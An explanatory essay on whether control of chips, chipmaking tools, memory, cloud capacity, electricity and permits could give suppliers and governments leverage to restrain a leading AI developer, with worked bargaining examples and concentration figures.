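# Physical bottlenecks as a check on a leading AI developer

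## Why might physical bottlenecks restrain a leading AI developer?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI develop and train advanced AI models, but they make very little of what the models run on. Other firms manufacture the chips, own many of the data centres that house them and generate the electricity. Governments grant or refuse the export licences, building permits and grid connections. To use its models to create new medicines or machines, a developer also needs laboratories, factories and trial patients, most of which it does not control.

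This dependence matters to people who worry about concentrated power. A leading developer is the company, or company backed by its government, with the most capable AI systems at a given time. It could pull far ahead of everyone else during the transition, the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most research and production. Its need for physical things might then give others one of their few remaining ways to restrain it.

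AI may improve quickly as software, because AI systems can do more and more of the work of writing and testing better AI on computers the developer already runs. The argument is that the developer still needs physical inputs to turn that improvement into wealth or force on a large scale, and that other people control those inputs and can set conditions before supplying them.

The step from software to physical inputs is the least studied. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but little about how hard any particular technology would be to build. The step also holds better for some goals than for others. A developer can grow rich by selling software over the internet while buying little beyond computing power, but it cannot build power stations or a fleet of drones with so few physical inputs.

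### Bottlenecks, chokepoints and leverage

A bottleneck is an input or step whose limited supply or speed holds back the whole process. A chokepoint is a hard-to-replace bottleneck that one or a few actors control. Leverage is the ability to change what a developer does by threatening to withhold something it needs.

A bottleneck can exist without a dominant firm. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, but no firm's market share explains the wait. By contrast, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML easily meets the test in Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which defines a chokepoint as an asset that has few substitutes, is protected by high barriers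 to newcomers, and would be hard for engineers to invent a way around. Yet Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK's AI Security Institute, concluded from interviews with former US and Dutch officials that ASML on its own gave the Netherlands little leverage over Washington.

Whoever controls a chokepoint may be able to use it in four ways, which people often conflate. The holder may charge more. It may delay delivery, which hurts most when the developer is racing a rival. It may block a project by refusing to supply it. Or it may supply the input only if the developer accepts conditions, such as outside testing of its models or a limit on the size of its next training run.

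Charging more is usually the easiest power to use, but it restrains the developer least. Akimitsu explains that when an input's price rises by a small percentage, the cost of the product rises by that percentage times the input's share of total cost. If a material makes up 1 per cent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price makes the chip about 1 per cent more expensive. Gallium, a metal produced almost entirely by China, makes up far less than 1 per cent. A seller of such a material can get rich without changing what the developer does. Akimitsu concludes that the threat to the developer is losing the material altogether. The powers more likely to restrain the developer are therefore delaying supply, vetoing it and setting terms. Setting terms is the hardest, because the holder needs a believable threat to refuse supply and a way to check whether the developer has kept its word.

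### Three feedback loops

How much a supplier could withhold depends on which kind of progress the developer is making. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways of using a trained model, and the more capable AI that results finds further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and even mine the raw materials.

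| Feedback loop | Main time lag | Who holds power when progress depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About three months, to train a new model | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print a stock of new chips | The same owners, with indirect power for the chip supply chain in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
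| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | Many companies and countries across the industrial base, probably including China and the Gulf states |

Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and developers can observe their own staff's workflows and generate the training data themselves. Chip research relies more on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and its experiments are physical. Chip production needs capable robots. Developers are openly pursuing the software loop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (October 2026), Mowshowitz read Anthropic's share-offering prospectus as making "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, the company's core business plan.

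These lags affect how much leverage suppliers have over the developer. If progress accelerates on software alone (a software intelligence explosion), the developer can rely on the chips and power supply it already has running. A company that controls next year's chips would have no leverage over an acceleration that ends this year. If the software feedback loop fades early, the developer has to wait for new hardware, and suppliers regain leverage. Forethought treats both outcomes as plausible. It also warns that the lags in the table are starting values, since better AI would help engineers build factories faster. Physical progress doesn't have to wait for robots either. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes an early phase in which AI directs large numbers of human workers. During that phase, the developer would still need those workers and permission from the countries they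 live in.

### From Hirschman to weaponized interdependence

The idea that trade gives one side power over the other is much older than AI. The economist Albert Hirschman gave it its classic form in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In his account, a large country steers its trade toward small partners, which come to depend on it far more than it depends on them. It can then use the threat of stopping trade as a political tool. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with eastern Europe, in which Germany paid above world prices for the region's exports. He accepted that such subsidies could buy influence, which is how some readers explained Germany's power, but he thought they were unnecessary because lopsided trade gives the larger country power whatever anyone intends. His later *Beyond asymmetry* gave reasons to doubt that the effect was as strong as the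 book had implied.

Hirschman wrote about pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, applied the idea to networks. Businesses looking for efficiency tend to route their dealings through a few hubs, and each newcomer has reason to join the hub others already use. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, grew from about 500 member firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in 2016. Nobody designed SWIFT as a weapon, but a state with legal authority over such a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, sums up the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's place in a network.

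Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs suitable laws and agencies to exploit its position. The United States could watch internet traffic through the companies on its soil but lacked domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off. Their theory also leaves out ordinary commodities with many sellers, so it fits lithography machines or advanced chipmaking better than steel or building labour. They tested it on financial messaging and the internet and mentioned supply chains only as a probable further case.

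They argue that established hubs are hard to displace in the short to medium term, but this optimism is open to challenge. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) agrees about the short term, since buyers cannot qualify a new supplier or process quickly, but adds that cutoffs encourage stockpiling, substitution and subsidised rival industries over a longer period. A chokepoint may therefore weaken faster once its holder starts to use it.

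### Five conditions for leverage

Dylan draws three conditions for leverage from the negotiations between the United States and the Netherlands over chip-making tools. These conditions concern a middle-sized state facing a great power, but they also apply to a supplier or government facing an AI developer. Forethought's time lags suggest a fourth condition, and Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect suggests a fifth.

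1. The developer has no easy substitute. A rival seller, a different process or a redesigned chip would all count as one.
2. Losing the input costs the developer more than the cutoff costs the holder.
3. The holder can withstand retaliation for as long as the dispute lasts. Dylan includes retaliation inside the same supply chain and retaliation elsewhere, for instance in finance or security.
4. The loss arrives in time. A developer with a large installed stock may reach its goal before it misses the new deliveries.
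5. The holder can check compliance. A chip seller knows how many chips it has shipped, which tells it little about what the buyer trains on them.

An example with invented figures shows how these factors interact. A supplier of a part used in new AI chips stops deliveries and demands that the developer hold back its next model until outsiders have tested it. Complying would cost the developer $12 billion. The supplier values the concession at $6 billion and loses $1 billion in profit for every month of the cutoff, so it will hold out for six months at most. The developer has one month of spare parts, after which it loses $3 billion a month.

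Over six months the developer would lose five times $3 billion, or $15 billion, which is more than the $12 billion that compliance costs. If it can see all this in advance, it gives way on the first day. In general the developer gives way when

d × (V/h − s) > K

where d is its monthly loss once the parts run out, s is the number of months its spare parts last, K is the cost of complying, V is what the concession is worth to the supplier and h is the supplier's monthly loss. The table changes one thing at a time.

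| Change to the example | Supplier holds out for | Developer's loss by then | Who gives way first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 months | $15 billion | Developer |
| Another source replaces two-thirds of the parts | 6 months | $5 billion | Supplier |
| The supplier relies more on this customer and loses $2 billion a month | 3 months | $6 billion | Supplier |
| Retaliation costs the supplier a further $2 billion a month | 2 months | $3 billion | Supplier |
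| The developer has four months of spare parts | 6 months | $6 billion | Supplier |
| The supplier cannot verify the promise and values it at only $3 billion | 3 months | $6 billion | Supplier |

In this example, the result reverses if any one condition fails, partly because the figures start close to the point where it changes. If the shortage cost the developer $10 billion a month, the developer would still give way in every row except the one with retaliation.

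In the first row, however, the developer would lose $12 billion by complying, while the supplier would gain only $6 billion. Both would do better if the developer paid the supplier $9 billion to drop the demand. This is the main objection to Hirschman, which *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) developed using bargaining theory. Lopsided dependence affects how two sides divide the gains from trade, but it does not necessarily win the stronger side political concessions, because both sides may prefer to settle in money. One side makes concessions only when that leaves both better off than a bargain over money alone, and the degree of dependence does not affect whether it does. In the example, the supplier would have to value the testing at more than $12 billion.

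The article's model has two governments with full information about each other, and real disputes are messier. With full information, neither side would ever need to carry out a cutoff, because both could work out the result beforehand. The model also allows for impatience. A side that needs the deal less can still do badly if it is in more of a hurry, and a developer racing its rivals is in a hurry. Still, the objection seems right about the central point, so one has to ask both how badly a developer needs an input and what the holder wants that money cannot buy.

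### Who holds the chokepoint

A supplier can decide who gets scarce capacity, write licence terms and choose which customers to support, but it mostly wants money. Its shareholders gain more from a high price than from a safety condition, and Dylan notes that ASML could charge much higher margins than it does. Left to themselves, suppliers would probably do more to raise a leading developer's costs than to restrain it.

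Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can restrain a developer faster than chipmakers can, because they can cut off chips that are already running rather than only withhold new ones. They are also well placed to see how much computing a customer uses. But developers can limit this leverage by using several providers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, but also warns that contracted capacity is not the same as capacity with power and permits. A developer that lost one provider might therefore have a contract with another but no working machines to move to.

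Anthropic's computing providers also depend on it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, revenue that the providers would put at risk by cutting it off. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the same contracts could squeeze Anthropic's margins if demand slowed, since its own customers can leave at any time.

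Governments are more likely to want something other than money, such as military advantage, public safety or a say in how the technology develops. The developer's home government has the widest choice of tools. It can restrict exports of chips, equipment, design software and materials, control access to cloud computing, screen investments and impose sanctions. It also has courts and inspectors to check compliance, and the developer cannot easily call on a stronger state to retaliate. The government is more likely to lack the will to act than the means, because if it sees the developer as a national asset in a contest with another country, slowing the developer down also harms its own interests.

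A foreign government may be willing to withhold supplies from a leading AI developer but unable to keep doing so for long. Taiwan's leading chipmakers, for instance, rely on imported equipment, software, materials and energy, and on foreign customers. The developer's home state can use any of these dependencies to apply pressure. It may also be able to withhold AI itself. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI, while almost every other state gets such AI through foreign cloud services and programming interfaces. As hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on those services, a country that withheld a chip-making tool would risk more each year.

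### Three views of the check

Opinions differ on how long this dependence could restrain a developer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years before AI is self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. She calls self-sufficiency a late milestone, and particular suppliers could lose their leverage well before it, once a developer still needed human labour but no longer needed theirs.

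The remaining view is that the leader can overcome this check through trade. It could sell software, designs and advice, pay each supplier enough to keep deliveries coming, and use what it buys to build replacements for the suppliers.

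## Who could withhold chips from an AI developer?

The companies with the most control over the supply of AI chips mostly do not sell to AI developers. ASML sells machines to chip factories, the factories sell chips to designers such as Nvidia, the designers sell to cloud companies, and the cloud companies rent computing power to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A company near the start of this chain could stop almost the entire supply of AI chips but would struggle to cut off only one developer, which a cloud company can do easily.

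### From design to cloud contract

Rubin, the generation of AI chips that Nvidia began producing in 2026, is made in a typical way. Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits with specialised design software, and three firms hold 74 per cent of the market for that software, according to Akimitsu. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. TSMC makes Rubin with its 3-nanometre process, a name that now refers to a generation of technology rather than a physical size. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chipmaking.

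TSMC cuts the wafer into logic dies, which do the calculating. These dies process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all HBM. TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using its version of advanced packaging, called CoWoS. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the logic dies and memory, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains.

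Server makers combine the finished chips with ordinary processors, circuit boards and optical links, and a shortage of any of these can also delay delivery. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reports that Broadcom, which helps other companies design AI chips, has named optical components and circuit boards as current limits. Finally, a cloud company installs the servers, and the developer signs a contract to use them.

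Buyers have power over suppliers as well. A memory maker's HBM must pass Nvidia's tests before Nvidia will put it in a chip, and a firm that misses one generation usually has to wait for the next. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, a consultancy's research note, reports that Nvidia approved all three memory makers for Rubin in June 2026 but gave SK Hynix an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of the business. The note treats Nvidia's approval as the bottleneck. That seems overstated, since all three makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, but a memory maker that needs Nvidia's approval would still think hard before defying it.

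### Why nobody has copied the EUV machine

TSMC's most advanced processes depend on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, turning them into plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine uses a vacuum, and mirrors instead of lenses. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the laser respectively. ASML took about two decades to get from early research to machines that chipmakers could use in mass production, which began around 2019. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV machine to market.

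An imitator would have to solve all these problems together, since a bright light source is useless with mirrors that scatter the beam. It would need its own equivalents of Zeiss and Trumpf. ASML also learned much of what it knows from machines running day and night in customers' factories. Stolen drawings would not supply that experience, so the imitator would also need a chipmaker willing to risk production on an unproven machine.

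ASML's monopoly is nearly complete, but using it against anyone would take effect slowly. If ASML stopped selling machines, those already in TSMC's factories would keep printing chips, at least until they needed ASML's spare parts and engineers. TSMC also plans to wait until 2030 to adopt ASML's next generation of EUV machines, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

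### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

The score for HBM is 4,174. The largest maker has about 57 per cent of the market, and shares of about 22 and 21 per cent for the other two would give this score (57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174). Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, which is 2.4 for HBM. Usage of the leading AI models scores only about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. Competition is therefore much stronger among developers than among the firms that make their chips.

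The table adds a rough estimate of how soon a refusal at each step would reduce deliveries, using Epoch AI's estimates of manufacturing time.

| Step | Who controls it | Index | Time until deliveries fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | Years |
| Logic wafers | TSMC, about 90% | not calculated | About 16 weeks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | About 8 weeks |
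| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 4,174 | About 8 weeks |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, about 86% | not calculated | The next shipment |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 63% together | 1,410 | Immediate, including chips already running |

The cloud has the lowest score in the table, but a cloud company can act fastest. The index also understates suppliers' power during a shortage. A chip designer that lost one of the three memory makers would normally turn to the other two. When those two have no spare output, each of the three can do nearly as much damage as a monopolist by withholding supply.

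Some of the highest scores are for minerals, where the holder is a country. China produces 99 per cent of the world's gallium (9,804), 87 per cent of its silicon metal (7,590) and 79 per cent of its tungsten (6,242), all of which go into chips. It also processes 93 per cent of the world's graphite (8,649) and 90 per cent of its rare earths (8,100), which matter more for power equipment. Most of this concentration comes from where the minerals are refined, not where the ore is found. For example, China has about 1 per cent of the world's cobalt ore but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt.

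This makes some minerals much weaker chokepoints than their scores suggest. Gallium needs no mine of its own, because refiners recover it as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. Western plants do about a third of the world's processing of that ore but recover almost no gallium. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing aluminium and zinc plants could supply five times current gallium output if their owners installed the equipment. Gallium scores almost as high as EUV lithography but would be far easier to replace, given a few years. Tungsten and rare-earth processing would be harder to replace because they have no good substitutes. For example, the main magnet made without rare earths is about a tenth as strong as one made with them.

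### Why lost supply matters more than price

Akimitsu's argument that the danger lies in lost supply is easy to accept for gallium, which is a tiny part of a chip's cost. It is less obvious for HBM, which Epoch AI estimates made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025. The four largest AI chip designers spent about $52 billion on components that year, including roughly $30 billion on memory. If memory prices doubled, the same chips would cost about $30 billion more to make. That would hurt, but companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI chips, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines.

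Now suppose instead that the price stays the same and the memory makers deliver 30 per cent less. Nvidia's B300 chip needs 288 gigabytes of HBM, and an extra logic die cannot make up for missing memory. The number of finished chips follows whichever part is scarcest:

chips finished = the smallest of (logic dies, sets of memory, packaging slots)

If chip designers have enough logic for 100 chips, memory for 70 and packaging for 90, they can finish only 70 chips. Bidding against one another for the memory would decide who got those chips but would not increase the total. The designers could make more chips by putting less memory in each, but this would reduce each chip's performance somewhat.

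### How much of the supply AI chips use

AI chips take up a much larger share of some production steps than others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest AI chip designers, used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used much of the remaining logic. An AI company that wanted more logic wafers could therefore outbid phone makers for them, but for packaging and HBM it was bidding almost entirely against other AI companies.

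Manufacturers do not publish these shares, so Epoch AI estimated them from other figures. It estimated how many chips each designer sold or had in stock, then used die sizes, memory per chip and typical defect rates to calculate the components needed. For total supply, it divided TSMC's revenue by estimated wafer prices, used Micron's statements about the size of the memory market, and interpolated between analysts' year-end estimates of packaging capacity. It also allowed for manufacturing time. TSMC makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so chips sold in 2025 used some wafers from 2024. Epoch AI ran the calculation thousands of times with different plausible inputs and reported the median result.

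The estimates are rough. Epoch AI acknowledges that in about 5 per cent of the runs, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, which is impossible. Its announcement of the components explorer also gives a lower packaging share, 80 to 85 per cent after the shortage eased during 2025. But no plausible error would close the gap between the shares for packaging and memory and the share for logic.

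### The scarcest step in 2026

The logic figure has quickly become dated. Through 2026 the main AI chip families have been moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which phones and laptops previously dominated. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, projected in March that AI would take just under 60 per cent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Its figures cover one process where Epoch AI's cover several, and they include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Still, AI's share is clearly rising, which leaves AI companies less capacity to gain by outbidding phone makers.

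They judged 3-nanometre wafers to be among the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, and thought packaging was easing. TSMC cannot increase wafer output quickly, because it has to build more cleanroom space before it can install more machines. In May, however, Epoch AI still considered memory the tightest constraint and expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. In July, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

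These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cortex Advisory cites an estimate that the packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20 per cent of demand early in 2026 to 10 per cent by the end of the year, so packaging could be easing and still hold customers back. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that by September TSMC was short of 3-nanometre capacity, newer 2-nanometre capacity and packaging at the same time. In October TSMC said it expected even tighter supply in 2027 and that chipmaking equipment was also scarce, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the company's earnings call.

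Advanced wafers and memory are probably the scarcest inputs now, with packaging close behind. TSMC controls both advanced wafers and packaging, which gives it a stronger position than any single memory maker.

### Renting from rivals

These shortages affect most developers indirectly. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* explains that when Anthropic or OpenAI signs a computing deal, it usually buys reserved chip capacity, networking and storage, while Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon order Nvidia's chips years ahead. The cloud companies therefore have places in Nvidia's queue that the developers lack.

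Cloud companies also invest in and compete with some of their customers. Google rents its own chips to Anthropic, owns a stake in the company and sells Gemini in competition with Anthropic's Claude. Amazon and Microsoft have likewise invested in developers whose models compete with their own. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* warns that such overlapping roles create conflicts of interest. It is hard to predict how a cloud company would act on these conflicts in a dispute with a developer. Cutting the developer off would lose the company money as an investor but might benefit it as a competitor. It could also give its own researchers the new machines first, which would be less visible than a cutoff.

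Google is much less exposed than a developer that rents computing power. It trains leading models on chips it designs, in data centres it runs, so no single cloud company or chip seller could stop it, though TSMC and the memory makers still could.

A developer without its own data centres can protect itself by using several kinds of chip. If its software runs on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, no single designer can stop it. But those chips may all come from one foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Chiam and colleagues list Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent chips, Amazon's Trainium3, Meta's in-house chip and AMD's MI350 as all using versions of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The leading designs also use memory from the same three makers.

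Alternatives to TSMC are better for packaging than for wafers. Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor for some chips, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's packaging technology to different degrees. Samsung makes some of Tesla's chips, but Wei, TSMC's chairman, said it takes about five years to choose a new foundry process, design for it, and build up production. He has an interest in making a switch sound hard, but Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC is clearly ahead of Samsung and Intel.

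Designing its own chip would free a developer from Nvidia but expose it more directly to TSMC. TSMC would know whose wafers it was making and could delay them without affecting other customers, whereas it may not know who will rent the chips it makes for Nvidia. The developer would also have to compete for capacity with Nvidia and Apple, which still dominate TSMC's allocations, Chen reports. Newer customers can still gain capacity, as Amazon recently did at 3 nanometres by expanding its own chip programme.

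### What a total cutoff would do

If every supplier refused to provide new chips to one developer, the chips it already had would keep working. The harm to the developer would depend on how fast those chips wore out and how fast everyone else's stock grew.

Packaging capacity is a rough measure of growth in AI hardware. The midpoints of the estimates used by Epoch AI and Cortex Advisory put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024, 70,000 at the end of 2025 and a projected 130,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity rose steadily and TSMC used all of it, it packaged about 310,000 wafers in 2024, 650,000 in 2025 and 1.2 million in 2026. More than half of the three-year total came in 2026, so the amount of AI hardware in the world roughly doubled that year. Computing power grew faster, because newer chips do more work per wafer.

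Chips wear out much more slowly. Cloud companies typically spread the cost of servers over five or six years, but that is an accounting choice, and many chips last longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them from faulty processors or memory. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 per cent of its chips a year. The true rate of permanent loss is probably lower, since operators can restart or repair many faulty chips.

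Companies usually retire chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but they no longer have that reason when no newer ones are coming. Old chips also keep their value in a shortage. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices were still rising for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old.

The table starts with 100 units of hardware and uses the pessimistic 9 per cent loss rate. It compares this stock with that of a developer whose hardware continues to double each year.

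| Years after the cutoff | Cut-off developer | Developer with normal deliveries | First as a share of second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 91 | 200 | 46% |
| 2 | 83 | 400 | 21% |
| 3 | 75 | 800 | 9% |

Almost all of the relative loss comes from missed deliveries. If no chips failed, the developer's share after three years would be 12.5 per cent instead of 9. The cutoff is mild in absolute terms, because at this failure rate more than half the chips would still work after seven years. The developer could keep doing nearly everything it did before, and perhaps more if its software improved.

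A cutoff restrains a leading developer mainly by letting others catch up, which requires that the others still get chips. An ASML embargo or a blockade of Taiwan would freeze everyone's hardware at about the same time, and whoever had the most chips then would still have the most a year later. The suppliers at the most concentrated steps in the chain have the greatest power to stop chips, but they are the least able to use it to reduce the leader's advantage.

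Two factors would give the cut-off developer more time. If TSMC refused new orders but finished the wafers already in production, deliveries would continue for about 16 weeks and, at the current pace, increase the developer's stock by another 24 per cent. The developer could also move chips from serving customers to research, though it would give up a great deal of revenue. If 60 of its 100 units served customers, moving half of them would raise its research capacity from 40 to 70, an increase that would normally take about ten months of deliveries.

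A developer that rents its chips is in a far weaker position, because someone else owns the chips it already uses. If a cloud company that supplied 40 per cent of its computing ended the contract, the developer would drop from 100 units of computing to 60 at once. Chip failures would take about five years to cause the same loss.

### Would suppliers refuse a customer?

Because of the shortage, suppliers would lose little money by turning away a single buyer. TSMC can offer the freed capacity to the next company in the queue. The memory makers can switch production to ordinary memory, which Chiam and colleagues report is now about as profitable as HBM, or more so, at the prices already agreed. Suppliers would lose more by cutting off Nvidia, because no other customer could quickly take its place.

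So far suppliers have used their position to make money and protect their markets. TSMC kept 67.7 per cent of its revenue after production costs in the second quarter of 2026, and Wei joked on the July call that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 per cent. He also said TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four or five times over, because its customers could not survive it. Smaller rises are possible, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes one for packaging. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that by October people in the supply chain thought TSMC was becoming more open about its bargaining power. But its best-known demand that month was commercial. According to 张, TSMC insisted on operating any factory it shared with Terafab, Elon Musk's chipmaking project, and Wei said the company did not mean to leave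 business to others. None of this suggests that TSMC wants a say in how developers train or test their models.

TSMC already has some of the information it would need to enforce conditions. To make sure its chips do not end up in storage, it checks the location, construction progress and server racks of its customers' data centres. In 2026 it also sent a team to examine power supplies and data-centre development in the United States, 박 reports. Such checks could show that a developer had more chips than it had declared, but not what it was running on them.

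An American company acting alone can generally refuse a customer, unless it has already signed a contract or is using a monopoly to shut out competition. Acting together is much riskier, because American and European law treats an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer as a boycott. US rules on collusion also apply to foreign companies that sell to Americans. In 2005 Samsung agreed to pay a $300 million US fine for fixing memory prices, and Hynix, now SK Hynix, agreed to pay $185 million. Akimitsu argues that antitrust authorities cannot reach the most concentrated parts of the supply chain because they lie abroad, which is largely true of merger reviews but not of collusion. Three memory makers or three cloud companies that jointly refused a developer on safety grounds would be taking a serious legal risk, unless a government ordered them to do it.

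TSMC could avoid that problem by acting alone, but it would still need help from its customers. To keep chips from a developer that rents computing power from cloud companies, TSMC would have to make Nvidia promise not to supply any cloud company that served the developer, and Nvidia would have to write the same condition into its own contracts. Each company in the chain would have to give up sales and watch its customers for evasion. Companies already do this to comply with US export controls on China, under threat of prosecution.

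## Can control of electricity and building permits restrain a developer?

An AI developer can keep using the chips it has if deliveries stop, but it cannot run any of them without electricity. In principle, this gives those who supply a data centre's power or permit its construction more control over the developer than TSMC or Nvidia has. But thousands of separate bodies share that control, most of them covering only a small area, and developers have found several ways around them.

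### How a large data centre gets power

The largest new AI data centres need a gigawatt or more of power, and one gigawatt can supply about 750,000 American homes. The builder starts by asking the local utility for a connection. The utility and the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand over a wide area, then work out whether existing lines and power stations can handle the load. If they can't, someone has to build more. The site also needs a substation, where transformers reduce the high voltage of the transmission lines. Local officials decide whether to allow a data centre on the site, and a state or county regulator has to approve any large fuel-burning generators.

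Companies typically want power within two years, Fortune (2026) reports, but the grid rarely supplies it that quickly. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the average wait for a 100-megawatt connection is seven years, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. The magazine also reports that large transformers take two to four years to arrive. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives a wait of five years for gas turbines, and Quartz (2026) gives a decade for new transmission lines. Many of these waits overlap, so the total delay depends more on the longest one than on their sum.

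| Step | Typical wait | Who can delay or refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid connection | About seven years in the busiest market | Utility and regional grid operator |
| New transmission line | About ten years | Utilities, state regulators and landowners |
| Large transformers | Two to four years | Manufacturers |
| Gas turbines for on-site power | About five years | Manufacturers |
| Air permit for on-site turbines | Six months or more | State or county regulator |
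| Land-use approval | Varies widely | Local government and sometimes voters |

Not all of this delay is physical. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects in connection queues worldwide, including power stations, batteries and data centres. It estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect. A data centre that agrees to switch off or use its own generators when the grid is short of power can often connect sooner, because the utility doesn't have to build enough capacity to supply it at those times. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes a new service of this kind on the mid-Atlantic grid.

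Most of the bodies in the table can delay a project more easily than they can refuse it. American utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their area on equal terms. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to speed up the connection of large users. The American Action Forum, a policy group, stresses that under the orders these users must be able to connect without discrimination. A utility that turned a developer away because of how it tested its models would probably break the law.

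Turbine makers have more freedom to refuse a developer. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and because their order books are full, they would lose little by refusing one buyer. But many other firms make smaller turbines and engines, and a developer can also buy or rent used ones.

### Faster than a chip cutoff, but easier to replace

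When the grid fails, batteries keep a data centre running for minutes and diesel generators for as long as fuel arrives. Once these run out, it can do no computing, whereas a developer cut off from new chips would still have about 90 per cent of its hardware a year later. The equipment needed to disconnect a site sometimes exists already. A Texas law of 2025 requires new sites that draw more than 75 megawatts to install it for use in grid emergencies, but the law is meant to prevent blackouts and gives nobody a general right to switch off a customer.

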